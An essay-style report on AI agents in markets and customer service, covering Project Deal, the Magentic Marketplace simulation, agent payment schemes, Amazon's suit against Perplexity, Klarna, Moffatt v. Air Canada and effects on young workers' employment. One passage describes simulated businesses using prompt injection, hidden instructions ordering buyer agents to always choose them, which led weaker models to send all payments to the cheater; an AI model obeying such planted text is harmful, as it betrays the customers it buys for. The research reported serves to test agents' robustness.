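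Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, without telling the staff how they differed. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The staff exchanged goods based only on the results of one all-Opus market. The same people offered the same things in all four, so Anthropic could compare how well the models did.

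| Measure | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that an item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 38% |

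Together, the two price effects imply that an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer should get about $5 more than a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer, or about a quarter of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same two people traded the same broken folding bike for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that these figures might overstate Opus's bargaining skill if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

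Telling an agent to bargain hard made much less difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set in the interview. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

Anthropic also suggests that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage, but there is less evidence for this. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If 61% of people really prefer the Opus results, a study would need about 170 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. But the employees saw the results of all four markets side by side. Real customers would see only one, so they would probably find the gap even harder to notice.

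### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which every customer and every business had its own agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. If a customer wants flautas at a place with live music, for example, the customer's agent searches a directory, messages some businesses, receives offers and pays for one.

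The researchers scored each purchase as

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who wants live music and pays $11 gains $11 at a restaurant that has it and loses $11 at one that doesn't.

When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total for customers. The agents did worse when they had to write their own search queries and page through the results, but the leading commercial models still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest business with the right items.

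Longer lists of results made the agents' choices worse. Going from three results to 100 lowered the customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses in such a market would gain more by answering quickly than by improving their products or cutting their prices.

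That test alone may not show that taking the first offer harms customers. If the competing offers were identical, like the restaurants in the researchers' test of search-result order, customers lost nothing by taking the first one. The drop with longer lists is better evidence of harm. The researchers suspect that a long list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable businesses, one of which then makes the first offer.

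The agents in Project Deal could wait for a better deal. Several bid up the price of a lab-grown ruby that Opus was selling, from $60 to $65. The newer model may explain this, but the rules of the market probably helped too. Anthropic's software gave the agents turns in random order, so none gained by being fast. A commercial marketplace could also reduce the advantage of speed by collecting offers for a few minutes before showing them to the buyer.

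Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some falsely claimed a mention in the Michelin guide or 50,000 satisfied customers, and some warned of food poisoning at their competitors. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the AI in text it reads, such as an order to always choose their restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injection. GPT-4o and two smaller open models fell for several tactics, and injections often led them to send all their payments to the cheating business.

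### What carries over to open markets

Project Deal is good evidence that agents can agree on trades that real owners then honour, but the conditions were very favourable. The traders were volunteers who worked together, spent the company's money and would see one another again, and most items were cheap. Nobody tried to defraud anyone, and nobody had to check who they were trading with or get a refund from a stranger.

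The Magentic Marketplace simulation included a lot of fraud, but it had no human participants and its agents owned nothing. A restaurant that lied about its Michelin listing faced no bad reviews, refunds or lawsuits, and there were no repeat customers to act on past experience. The simulation therefore probably overstates how profitable cheating would be in a lasting market. Its models are also more than a year old, and the more capable ones mostly resisted manipulation better.

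In both experiments, the organisers made the legal and physical arrangements that a business would have to make itself. Anthropic guaranteed that the owners would carry out the deals, and the employees delivered the goods by hand.

### How agents pay

An agent that buys from strangers needs a way to pay that the seller will accept. The card networks have kept a person behind every payment. Visa links each agent's transaction to a verified cardholder and that person's explicit instruction. According to The Paypers' *Visa expands agentic commerce access in Europe*, a purchase works roughly like this:

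1. The cardholder sets the limits within which the agent may buy.
2. The agent browses a shop's website and picks an item. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets the shop recognise it as a verified agent and tell it apart from other automated traffic.
3. The agent starts the payment, and a passkey, a cryptographic login tied to the cardholder, authenticates it for the bank.

Mastercard has a similar scheme called Agent Pay. Its Verifiable Intent feature records what the buyer wanted as part of the payment, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. If an agent overspent, as in the Proskauer lawyers' example of the running shoes, the shopper would probably still owe the seller, since the agent's purchase binds its user, but could use the record to prove that the software had not followed the instruction.

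Few people seem to use these schemes so far. By December 2025 Visa had counted hundreds of purchases by agents, and it predicted that millions of consumers would buy through agents by the 2026 holiday season. In November 2026 its programme had more than 175 card issuers in 45 markets, and it was inviting merchants and payment firms to test whether their systems were ready (Visa, 2026). Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said that autumn that the market was in its early days, with volumes growing every week but not yet significant.

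Cards also work poorly for very small payments. Xu points out that payment processors charge a minimum of around $0.30, which is impractical when an agent is paying a tenth of a cent for one database query. The x402 protocol, which anyone who can write a script can use, handles such payments with stablecoins. A program requests data from a website, and the site replies with a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed authorisation to pay, and a company called a facilitator records the transfer on a blockchain and covers the network fee.

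### How many of the payments are real

Promoters of x402 point to well over a hundred million payments as evidence that an economy of AI agents already exists. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim by tracing 136.7 million payments made on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments averaged about 32 cents.

A payment counted as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or if the money never left a closed group of wallets. It counted as internal if the payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group but some of the money left the group. About 21% of the payments were fictitious and 64% were internal. One operator divided $10,000 among 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single address. Of the money that address received, 98% went back to the wallet that had supplied the $10,000.

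Faking activity this way is cheap because the facilitator pays the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce the full count of 136.7 million for about $356,000 in network fees. An internal payment may be genuine, since a company that manages wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern, but it isn't evidence of demand from an independent buyer.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the analysis firm TRM Labs, covers three blockchains and adds a test for whether a payer looks like an AI agent. A payer passes the loose version if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. To pass the strict version, it must also keep up this pattern for months and either appear in a public registry of agents or buy from more than one seller.

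| Payments through x402 | Value |
|---|---|
| **Ling and colleagues, Base, September 2025 to June 2026** | |
| All payments | $44.1 million |
| Not provably fictitious | $20.3 million |
| Paid to someone outside the payer's group | $12.8 million |
| Of that, paid to a service in the public catalogue | $0.19 million |
| **Hodge, three blockchains, May 2025 to September 2026** | |
| All payments | $52.7 million |
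| Left after removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers | $25.6 million |
| Looks like an agent, loose test | $1.9 million |
| Looks like an agent, strict test | $0.15 million |

Hodge estimates the agents' spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. The true figure could be higher, because an agent that always buys the same thing at the same price looks like an ordinary script, or lower, because a person can write a script that varies its payments. For comparison, the 69 people in Project Deal traded about $4,000 worth of goods in a week.

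So agents can already pay without a bank or an identity check, as Xu proposed, but they have bought very little that way. Hodge adds that the protocol doesn't establish who is responsible for a payment, and that most owners don't use the voluntary registries. This hardly matters for a database query worth a tenth of a cent, but it would matter to a mug supplier who might need to sue.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

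A shop may refuse an AI agent even if the agent has a customer's permission and a valid card. Before Perplexity released its web browser, Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity launched the browser's shopping assistant anyway and declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

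On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a temporary injunction against Perplexity over its Comet browser. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data.

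The Ninth Circuit suspended that order while it considered the appeal, then threw the order out on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the anti-hacking statute to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges saw the assistant as the customer's tool, so the customer was the one entering the store, which Amazon allows. They therefore didn't need to weigh the customer's permission against Amazon's refusal.

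The judges reached the same result under California's parallel statute. They also thought an order against Perplexity would hold back a new technology, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity*. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, the court sent the lawsuit back to Judge Chesney's court for further proceedings.

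For now, a customer's permission probably protects an agent's maker from this kind of hacking claim in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Amazon still doesn't have to serve the agent, and it can ban outside agents in its customers' terms and try to detect them. The reasoning also doesn't help an agent that isn't shopping for anyone.

A shop that can recognise agents by their labels can serve them with confidence, as Visa hopes, but it can also turn them away. Amazon has reasons beyond security to turn them away, since it earns money from advertising and agents may be more likely than people to ignore ads.

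Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguish agents that customers bring from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends out and which work only there. A customer's own agent can compare Amazon with its rivals, while one that Amazon supplies may favour what Amazon wants to sell. (One of the paper's five authors works for Amazon.) If shops admit only their own agents, customers lose much of the benefit of easy comparison shopping.

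### Smaller firms or bigger ones

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing on a price, writing a contract and checking the result. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because these costs make it cheaper to do some things in-house than to buy them on the market. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to do much of this work at very low cost, which would change what firms make themselves and what they buy.

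Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give reasons to expect firms to grow rather than shrink. A firm becomes harder and more expensive to run as it grows, because managers can't pass on everything they know and employees may slack off. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can try to build them so that they don't slack off. If agents make it cheaper to run a large firm, the main limit on its size weakens.

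Suppose Ana needs designs for her mugs and can use either an employee or a freelancer. The employee costs $25 per design plus $5 for supervision. The freelancer charges $24, but finding one and agreeing on terms costs another $10.

| Cost per design | Employee | Freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $30 | $34 |
| Agents cut the cost of finding and contracting to $2 | $30 | $26 |
| Agents also cut the cost of supervision to $0.50 | $25.50 | $26 |

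Ana keeps the work in-house today. She would buy it from outside if agents made only the market cheaper to use, but would bring it back in-house if they also made supervision cheaper. Whether firms shrink therefore depends on which cost falls further, and that may differ between industries.

Hadfield and Koh add two other forces that favour large firms. An agent's work produces data that can improve every other copy in the firm, so the biggest producers may also learn fastest. Agents may also carry skills from one industry to another. In a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh, as it becomes cheaper for a firm to combine different skills, an economy of many specialists can suddenly become one with a few firms active across industries. Hadfield and Koh raise these points as research questions and have no data yet on what happens to firms that use agents.

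Prices won't necessarily fall either. The internet mostly didn't make sellers charge nearly the same price for the same thing, though many economists expected it to. In experiments, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between their owners, and Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after 2017.

Making bargaining easier can also prevent deals. Suppose Ana would sell a used printer for $100 and a buyer would pay up to $200, so a sale would create $100 of gain. If each of them tells their agent to insist on at least $70 of it, the agents will never agree. Each instruction makes sense if the other side gives in, and having an agent that can haggle for months makes it easier to hold out. Bargaining instructions had little effect in Project Deal, but colleagues selling items like ping-pong balls have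 less reason to hold out than companies do.

### Brokers first

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to spread first in markets where people already hire someone to act for them, such as property, recruitment and financial advice. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many possible partners, and customers have little experience, as when someone buys a house once in ten years. An AI agent could read every listing, contact hundreds of sellers and keep searching for months.

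These professionals' fees could also fall. Human brokers can charge a percentage of the price partly because good ones are scarce, whereas a company can copy a good AI agent at almost no cost. If results improve with more computing power, customers may still pay more when more is at stake, but the money would go to whoever supplies the agent.

Some brokers should be safer from AI agents than others, depending on how easily their clients can explain what they want. A person selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to tell an AI agent. A buyer may care about the light, the neighbours and the journey to work, and may not know how much each matters until they see the place. In a model by Annie Liang that both papers cite, when many such qualities matter, a person does better by meeting two possible partners than by letting an imperfect AI copy of themselves search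 an unlimited number. A ten-minute interview can miss a lot, as when a Project Deal agent bought someone a second snowboard.

Brokers also do more than search. An estate agent opens the door for a viewing and notices the damp. In many places the agent also needs a licence, which the state can take away. An AI agent could take over most of the searching and bargaining but might still have to pay someone for the rest, though probably for a few hours' work rather than a share of the price.

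Agents may even create work for people who screen applications. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, each applicant gains by letting an agent send hundreds of applications, and employers get more than they can handle. Shahidi and colleagues think platforms may respond by charging a fee per post or checking that a human is behind it. A $1 fee would hardly bother someone applying for five jobs, but 500 applications would cost $500.

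## Klarna and Air Canada: what a firm gains and risks by removing people

Large firms have handed more work to AI in customer service than in most other jobs. Most of this work is reading questions and looking up answers, which requires no physical work, and few laws have required a person to do it. Whether a firm keeps its human workers therefore depends mostly on how much it saves by removing them and how much it loses when the AI makes mistakes.

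### Klarna

Klarna is a Swedish bank known for "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers delay or spread their payments. In early 2024 it launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. In its first month, according to OpenAI, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers were as satisfied with it as with people, got their answers in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and made 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, or about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents.

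OpenAI and Klarna both had reasons to advertise these results. OpenAI was selling the technology, and Klarna was reportedly planning to sell shares to the public. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had told OpenAI that he wanted the company to be its "favorite guinea pig", according to Fortune (2024).

Klarna's estimate of how many agents' work its assistant does depends heavily on how the company counts. The 2024 figures imply about 3,300 conversations a month per agent. In 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant handled 1.3 million errands a month, the work of about 800 people, according to OODAloop. That is about 1,600 errands per person, and at the 2024 rate it would be the work of only about 400 people. Both rates could be right if one errand often takes several conversations. By November 2025 he had raised the claim to 853 agents and $60 million saved, according to GPA's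 *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

Most of the people whose work the assistant took over were employed by outside firms that Klarna pays for customer service. Siemiatkowski says these firms moved the agents to other clients, so nobody lost their job (Customer Experience Dive). That may be true of the agents who were there at the time, but the firms probably needed fewer new ones.

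*Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) reports that Klarna's own workforce fell from more than 7,000 in 2022 to under 3,000. These figures exclude outsourced agents, though people often cite the fall as an effect of the assistant. In 2024 Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the assistant had caused no layoffs in the short term and that the 2022 cuts were a separate matter. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* gives a total of 3,149 at the end of 2025, including 354 consultants, down from 3,841 a year earlier. During the year, 740 employees (22%) left.

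Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without any layoffs. If it started with 3,000, lost a fifth each year and replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 within two years. Klarna could replace about half of those who leave and still meet his forecast.

In May 2025 Klarna started hiring human agents again. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. Many journalists took this as a retreat from AI. He denied it, and the assistant continued to handle most simple questions. In February 2026 he described human help as a "VIP experience". Klarna now also recruits its own customers as agents, who choose when to work, much as Uber drivers do. As of November 2026 it uses AI for routine inquiries and people for complicated ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human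 Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026).

Klarna's income helps explain this split. In 2025 it had 118 million active customers and net operating income of 28.1 billion Swedish kronor, or roughly $25 per customer. At $20 an hour, a ten-minute chat with an agent costs more than Klarna takes in from an average customer in a month.

The evidence on service quality is weak. According to Finextra, Klarna claimed in 2025 that customer service costs per transaction had fallen 40% in two years while satisfaction held steady, but IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* reports that satisfaction fell sharply. After customers contact support, Klarna asks them how satisfied they were and whether their problem was solved. Separate scores for the assistant and for human agents would help, but they would make the assistant look better than it is, because human agents get the harder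 cases.

### Salesforce and IKEA

Salesforce, an American business software company, made deeper cuts among its own staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in September 2025 that it had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents had taken over much of the work. The company said it had moved hundreds of these people to other jobs. Salesforce sells AI agents for customer service, so the cuts also advertised its product.

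In 2023, a chatbot handled about 47% of customer inquiries at Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores. Ingka retrained many of its roughly 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers, a business with €1.3 billion in revenue. An adviser who helps someone choose a kitchen can bring in far more than an agent who looks up delivery dates, so Ingka had better uses for its staff than Klarna did.

Surveys suggest that many employers regret some of their cuts. In a Careerminds survey, about two-thirds of 600 human resources leaders involved in AI layoffs said their companies had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs. In a Robert Half survey, 32% of 2,000 US hiring managers had cut a role because of AI and then hired for it again. Careerminds sells services to companies that lay people off, and Robert Half is a recruitment firm, so both profit when companies think they need advice or new staff.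 The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 large organisations and found that those with deeper cuts generally did no better financially.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduced fare. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline offered only a $200 coupon.

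Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The airline may not have meant to go that far. But the argument would have failed for human staff too, since an employer is normally liable for what its employees tell customers.

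Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's answer was misleading.
3. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. A customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website less than another.
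5. Moffatt lost money as a result and would not have flown at the full fare.

He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

A better-prepared company might win on the third point. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot and relied on contract terms it never produced. A company with records of testing and human checks could argue that it had been careful, even if the checks missed the error.

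The decision doesn't bind other courts. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, called it both a milestone and an incremental step from earlier rulings about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the decision analysed the problem only superficially.

Two weeks later a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result without relying on that ruling. A business information service's software had automatically published a false report that a company was about to be struck off the register for lack of assets. The court held the service responsible because it had chosen to use the software to answer its users' searches.

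A court in the US state of Georgia reached the opposite result in a defamation case in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because OpenAI warned users about mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the claim. Warnings should help an airline less, because users can check a general chatbot's answer with a better source, but the airline is the best source on its own fares.

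### When a human check pays for itself

A firm that cares only about money keeps a human check if

A check saves a firm money when the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the loss per error and the firm's share of that loss, exceeds the cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs $4 per case and cuts errors from 2% to 0.5%. If an error costs $200 and the firm bears all of it, the check saves $3 per case (1.5% of $200), which is less than it costs, so the firm drops it. If an error costs $400, the check saves $6 and the firm keeps it. If customers bear the loss, the firm saves nothing and drops the check in both cases.

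Dropping the check is reasonable at $200, even if customers bear the losses, because the check costs more than the harm it prevents. At $400, dropping it is a problem because the firm saves $4 per case while its customers lose $6.

The check breaks even when errors cost the firm an average of $267 each. If Air Canada's check also cost $4 and each successful claim cost it $812, about one in three misled customers would have to claim and win for the check to break even. Very few people would spend fifteen months pursuing $650. The airline also sold two tickets that Moffatt wouldn't have bought at full price, so if the seats would otherwise have been empty, it gained from every misled customer who gave up.

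A firm can also review only the cases most likely to contain errors. Suppose software can pick out the fifth of cases that contain four-fifths of the errors. Reviewing only those costs $0.80 per case on average. If the reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors they see, the overall error rate falls from 2% to 0.8%, which saves $2.40 per case even at $200 per error. The firm needs only a fifth as many reviewers. Klarna's division of work follows the same logic. This approach fails when the AI is confidently wrong, as Waymo's cars were when they didn't recognise a closed road.

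Better AI can lead a firm to remove its remaining reviewers. Suppose a second model costs a few cents per case and halves the error rate to 1%. If each error costs $400, a person who lowers the rate further to 0.5% saves only $2 per case, less than the $4 the human check costs. The firm would then drop the check even though it bears the whole loss from errors. It would keep people only where an error costs more than $800. That might still be a lot of work if firms trust AI agents with bigger decisions.

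### Insurance

Insurance can remove a firm's reason to check. If an insurer pays 80% of each $400 loss and charges the same premium whether or not the firm checks, the check saves the firm only $1.20. If the insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the firm bears the full loss and keeps the check.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. They apply to claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI includes any trained model that can create content or responses. A customer service chatbot based on a language model would therefore count.

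It is unclear how many insurers use AI exclusions. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing them to implementing them. In July the insurance lawyer Alana McMullin told Carrier Management (2026) that she expected rapid adoption but that nobody yet knew how broad the exclusions would be. Some insurers might prefer to charge extra for the risk, because customers who use AI everywhere won't want a policy that leaves it out.

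These three exclusions wouldn't have mattered to Air Canada, because overpaying for a ticket is neither an injury nor damage to property. Errors and omissions insurance, which covers bad advice and faulty services, is more relevant. The insurer Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for those that protect directors and officers. The exclusion reportedly applies to any use of AI, including a failure to spot content that someone else made with it.

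Other insurers now sell AI cover explicitly, though exclusions are more common, according to the law firm Fenwick. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London for losses from chatbot errors. It pays only if the AI performs worse than it did when the cover began. A chatbot that has always been wrong 2% of the time wouldn't trigger a payout, so the firm using it still has a reason to check for ordinary mistakes.

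An exclusion works as an incentive only if the firm can pay for the harm itself. Otherwise it leaves the victims with less.

### Taxes and required reviews

Taxes raise the cost of employing people to do checks. US employers owe payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, and Swedish employers owe about 31%. Neither country charges payroll tax on a software subscription. Since 2025, US firms have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment and domestically developed software in the first year. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at 25.5% to 33.5% but equipment and software at about 5%.

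If the $4 is only the reviewer's wage, payroll tax changes the decision when the check is close to breaking even:

| Loss per error | Condition | Saving to the firm per case | Cost of the check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Firm bears all of it | $6.00 | $4.00 | Kept |
| $400 | Half the customers never claim | $3.00 | $4.00 | Dropped |
| $400 | Insurer pays 80% at a flat premium | $1.20 | $4.00 | Dropped |
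| $300 | No payroll tax | $4.50 | $4.00 | Kept |
| $300 | US payroll tax | $4.50 | $4.31 | Kept |
| $300 | Swedish payroll tax | $4.50 | $5.26 | Dropped |

Liability therefore has a larger effect than payroll tax in these examples. Taxes probably matter more when a firm decides whether to automate the whole job, because the wages at stake are much higher.

Legislatures can also require firms to keep a person involved. Two EU directives affect Klarna directly. From June 2026, one lets consumers who deal with a chatbot or similar tool ask for a human before they sign a contract for a financial service, and in justified cases afterwards. From November 2026, the other lets people applying for consumer credit ask for a person to review the decision if the lender used automated processing to assess whether they can repay. Some rules on dismissal also require a person to be involved.

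Such rules guarantee that a person is available but do little to ensure that the person checks the work carefully. At $24 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $4 and a thirty-second review costs $0.20. A firm that has to provide a reviewer but doesn't pay for the errors can satisfy many rules with the shorter one.

### The person who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that such a reviewer will be blamed for failures they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes more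 than the confusing signals from the machines.

Legal blame for an automated system's mistake can fall on the worker supervising it rather than the firm. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been streaming a television show on a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was careless, so the blame was partly deserved. But Uber had created a job that meant watching for hours a system that rarely needed help, and crash investigators criticised the company for supervising its drivers poorly.

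Air Canada tried to shift the blame to its software. Tribunals are unlikely to accept that while software has no money or legal standing, so a company that wants to pass on blame needs a person or another company to take it.

In customer service, a firm can't easily pass the cost of errors on to its own employees, because it is normally liable for their mistakes. It can pass that cost on to an outside firm by contract. Suppose an outside firm's thirty-second review catches no errors, but the contract makes that firm pay a tenth of the losses. At $400 per error and a 2% error rate, this saves the company $0.80 per case for a review that costs $0.20, so the company would keep the reviewers even though they do nothing for its customers.

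### Whether reviewers catch errors

In experiments, people are bad at finding rare mistakes. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in images of cluttered objects, a task modelled on baggage screening. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who review the work of an AI with a 2% error rate are in a situation close to the 1% case.

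A wrong suggestion from an AI can mislead even experienced reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The researchers deliberately made the suggestions wrong more often than a good system would, so the experiment shows how strongly people can defer to a machine but not how often this happens in a clinic.

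Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. This suggests that human review could make results worse as AI improves, though most experiments gave people little time to learn where the AI fails.

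If reviewers catch a quarter of the errors instead of three-quarters, the $4 check saves only $2 at $400 per error, so it wastes money for everyone, including the customers. Ben Green (2022) reached a similar conclusion about the public sector after examining 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and he argues that such rules can make a flawed system look acceptable.

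Speaking to an employee also doesn't guarantee that a customer will learn of a chatbot's mistake. Moffatt phoned Air Canada the same day the chatbot answered him and asked about the bereavement discount. The employee quoted a fare of about $380 each way, and there is no evidence that either of them mentioned applying for the discount after the trip.

Firms can improve human review by measuring how many errors it misses. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many threats they miss. A bank could slip known wrong answers into its reviewers' work in the same way. The bank would then know whether the check cuts errors to 0.5% or only to 1.5%, and an insurer could ask for that number before setting the premium.

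## Young workers in AI-exposed jobs: what payrolls and economic models show

The outside firms that answered Klarna's customers reportedly moved their staff to other clients, though they probably hired fewer new people. If many employers keep their staff but hire less, AI will affect people looking for a first job long before many current workers lose theirs. Economists test this by comparing exposed occupations, where AI can do a large share of the tasks, with jobs such as cleaning, where it can do very little.

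### The payroll evidence

The most detailed data come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then followed each age group separately.

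Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. About half of the 19% shortfall is growth that didn't happen, and the rest is the fall in employment.

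Older workers show no comparable gap. In the same two exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the totals. Employment at these firms rose by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed group. National figures don't show mass job losses either. US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest since January 2025, according to *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026).

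The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in the jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Suppose a firm has 100 workers aged 22 to 25 and hires 25 new 22-year-olds a year to replace the 25 who turn 26. If it hires only 20 a year, it will have 80 young workers after four years without having dismissed anyone. The number of older staff stays the same for a while, but a firm that hired fewer 22-year-olds in 2023 may have fewer 30-year-olds in 2031.

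Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on Claude use, which separate requests to do a task (automation) from requests for help with it. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in how much an occupation's use of Claude leaned towards automation. The difference was about 4 points for people in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 40. In occupations where people mostly used Claude for help, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. This is the best evidence that AI itself is involved, because most other causes wouldn't vary with how people use a chatbot.

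One possible reason is that AI is good at what people learn from books and manuals, which is most of what new graduates know, and less good at what people learn on the job. AI also makes training graduates a worse investment. Suppose a firm pays a graduate $50,000 for work worth $45,000 and earns back the $5,000 difference once the graduate is skilled. If an AI system can do the same work for $5,000, the firm is in effect spending $45,000, rather than $5,000, to train someone a rival may hire away.

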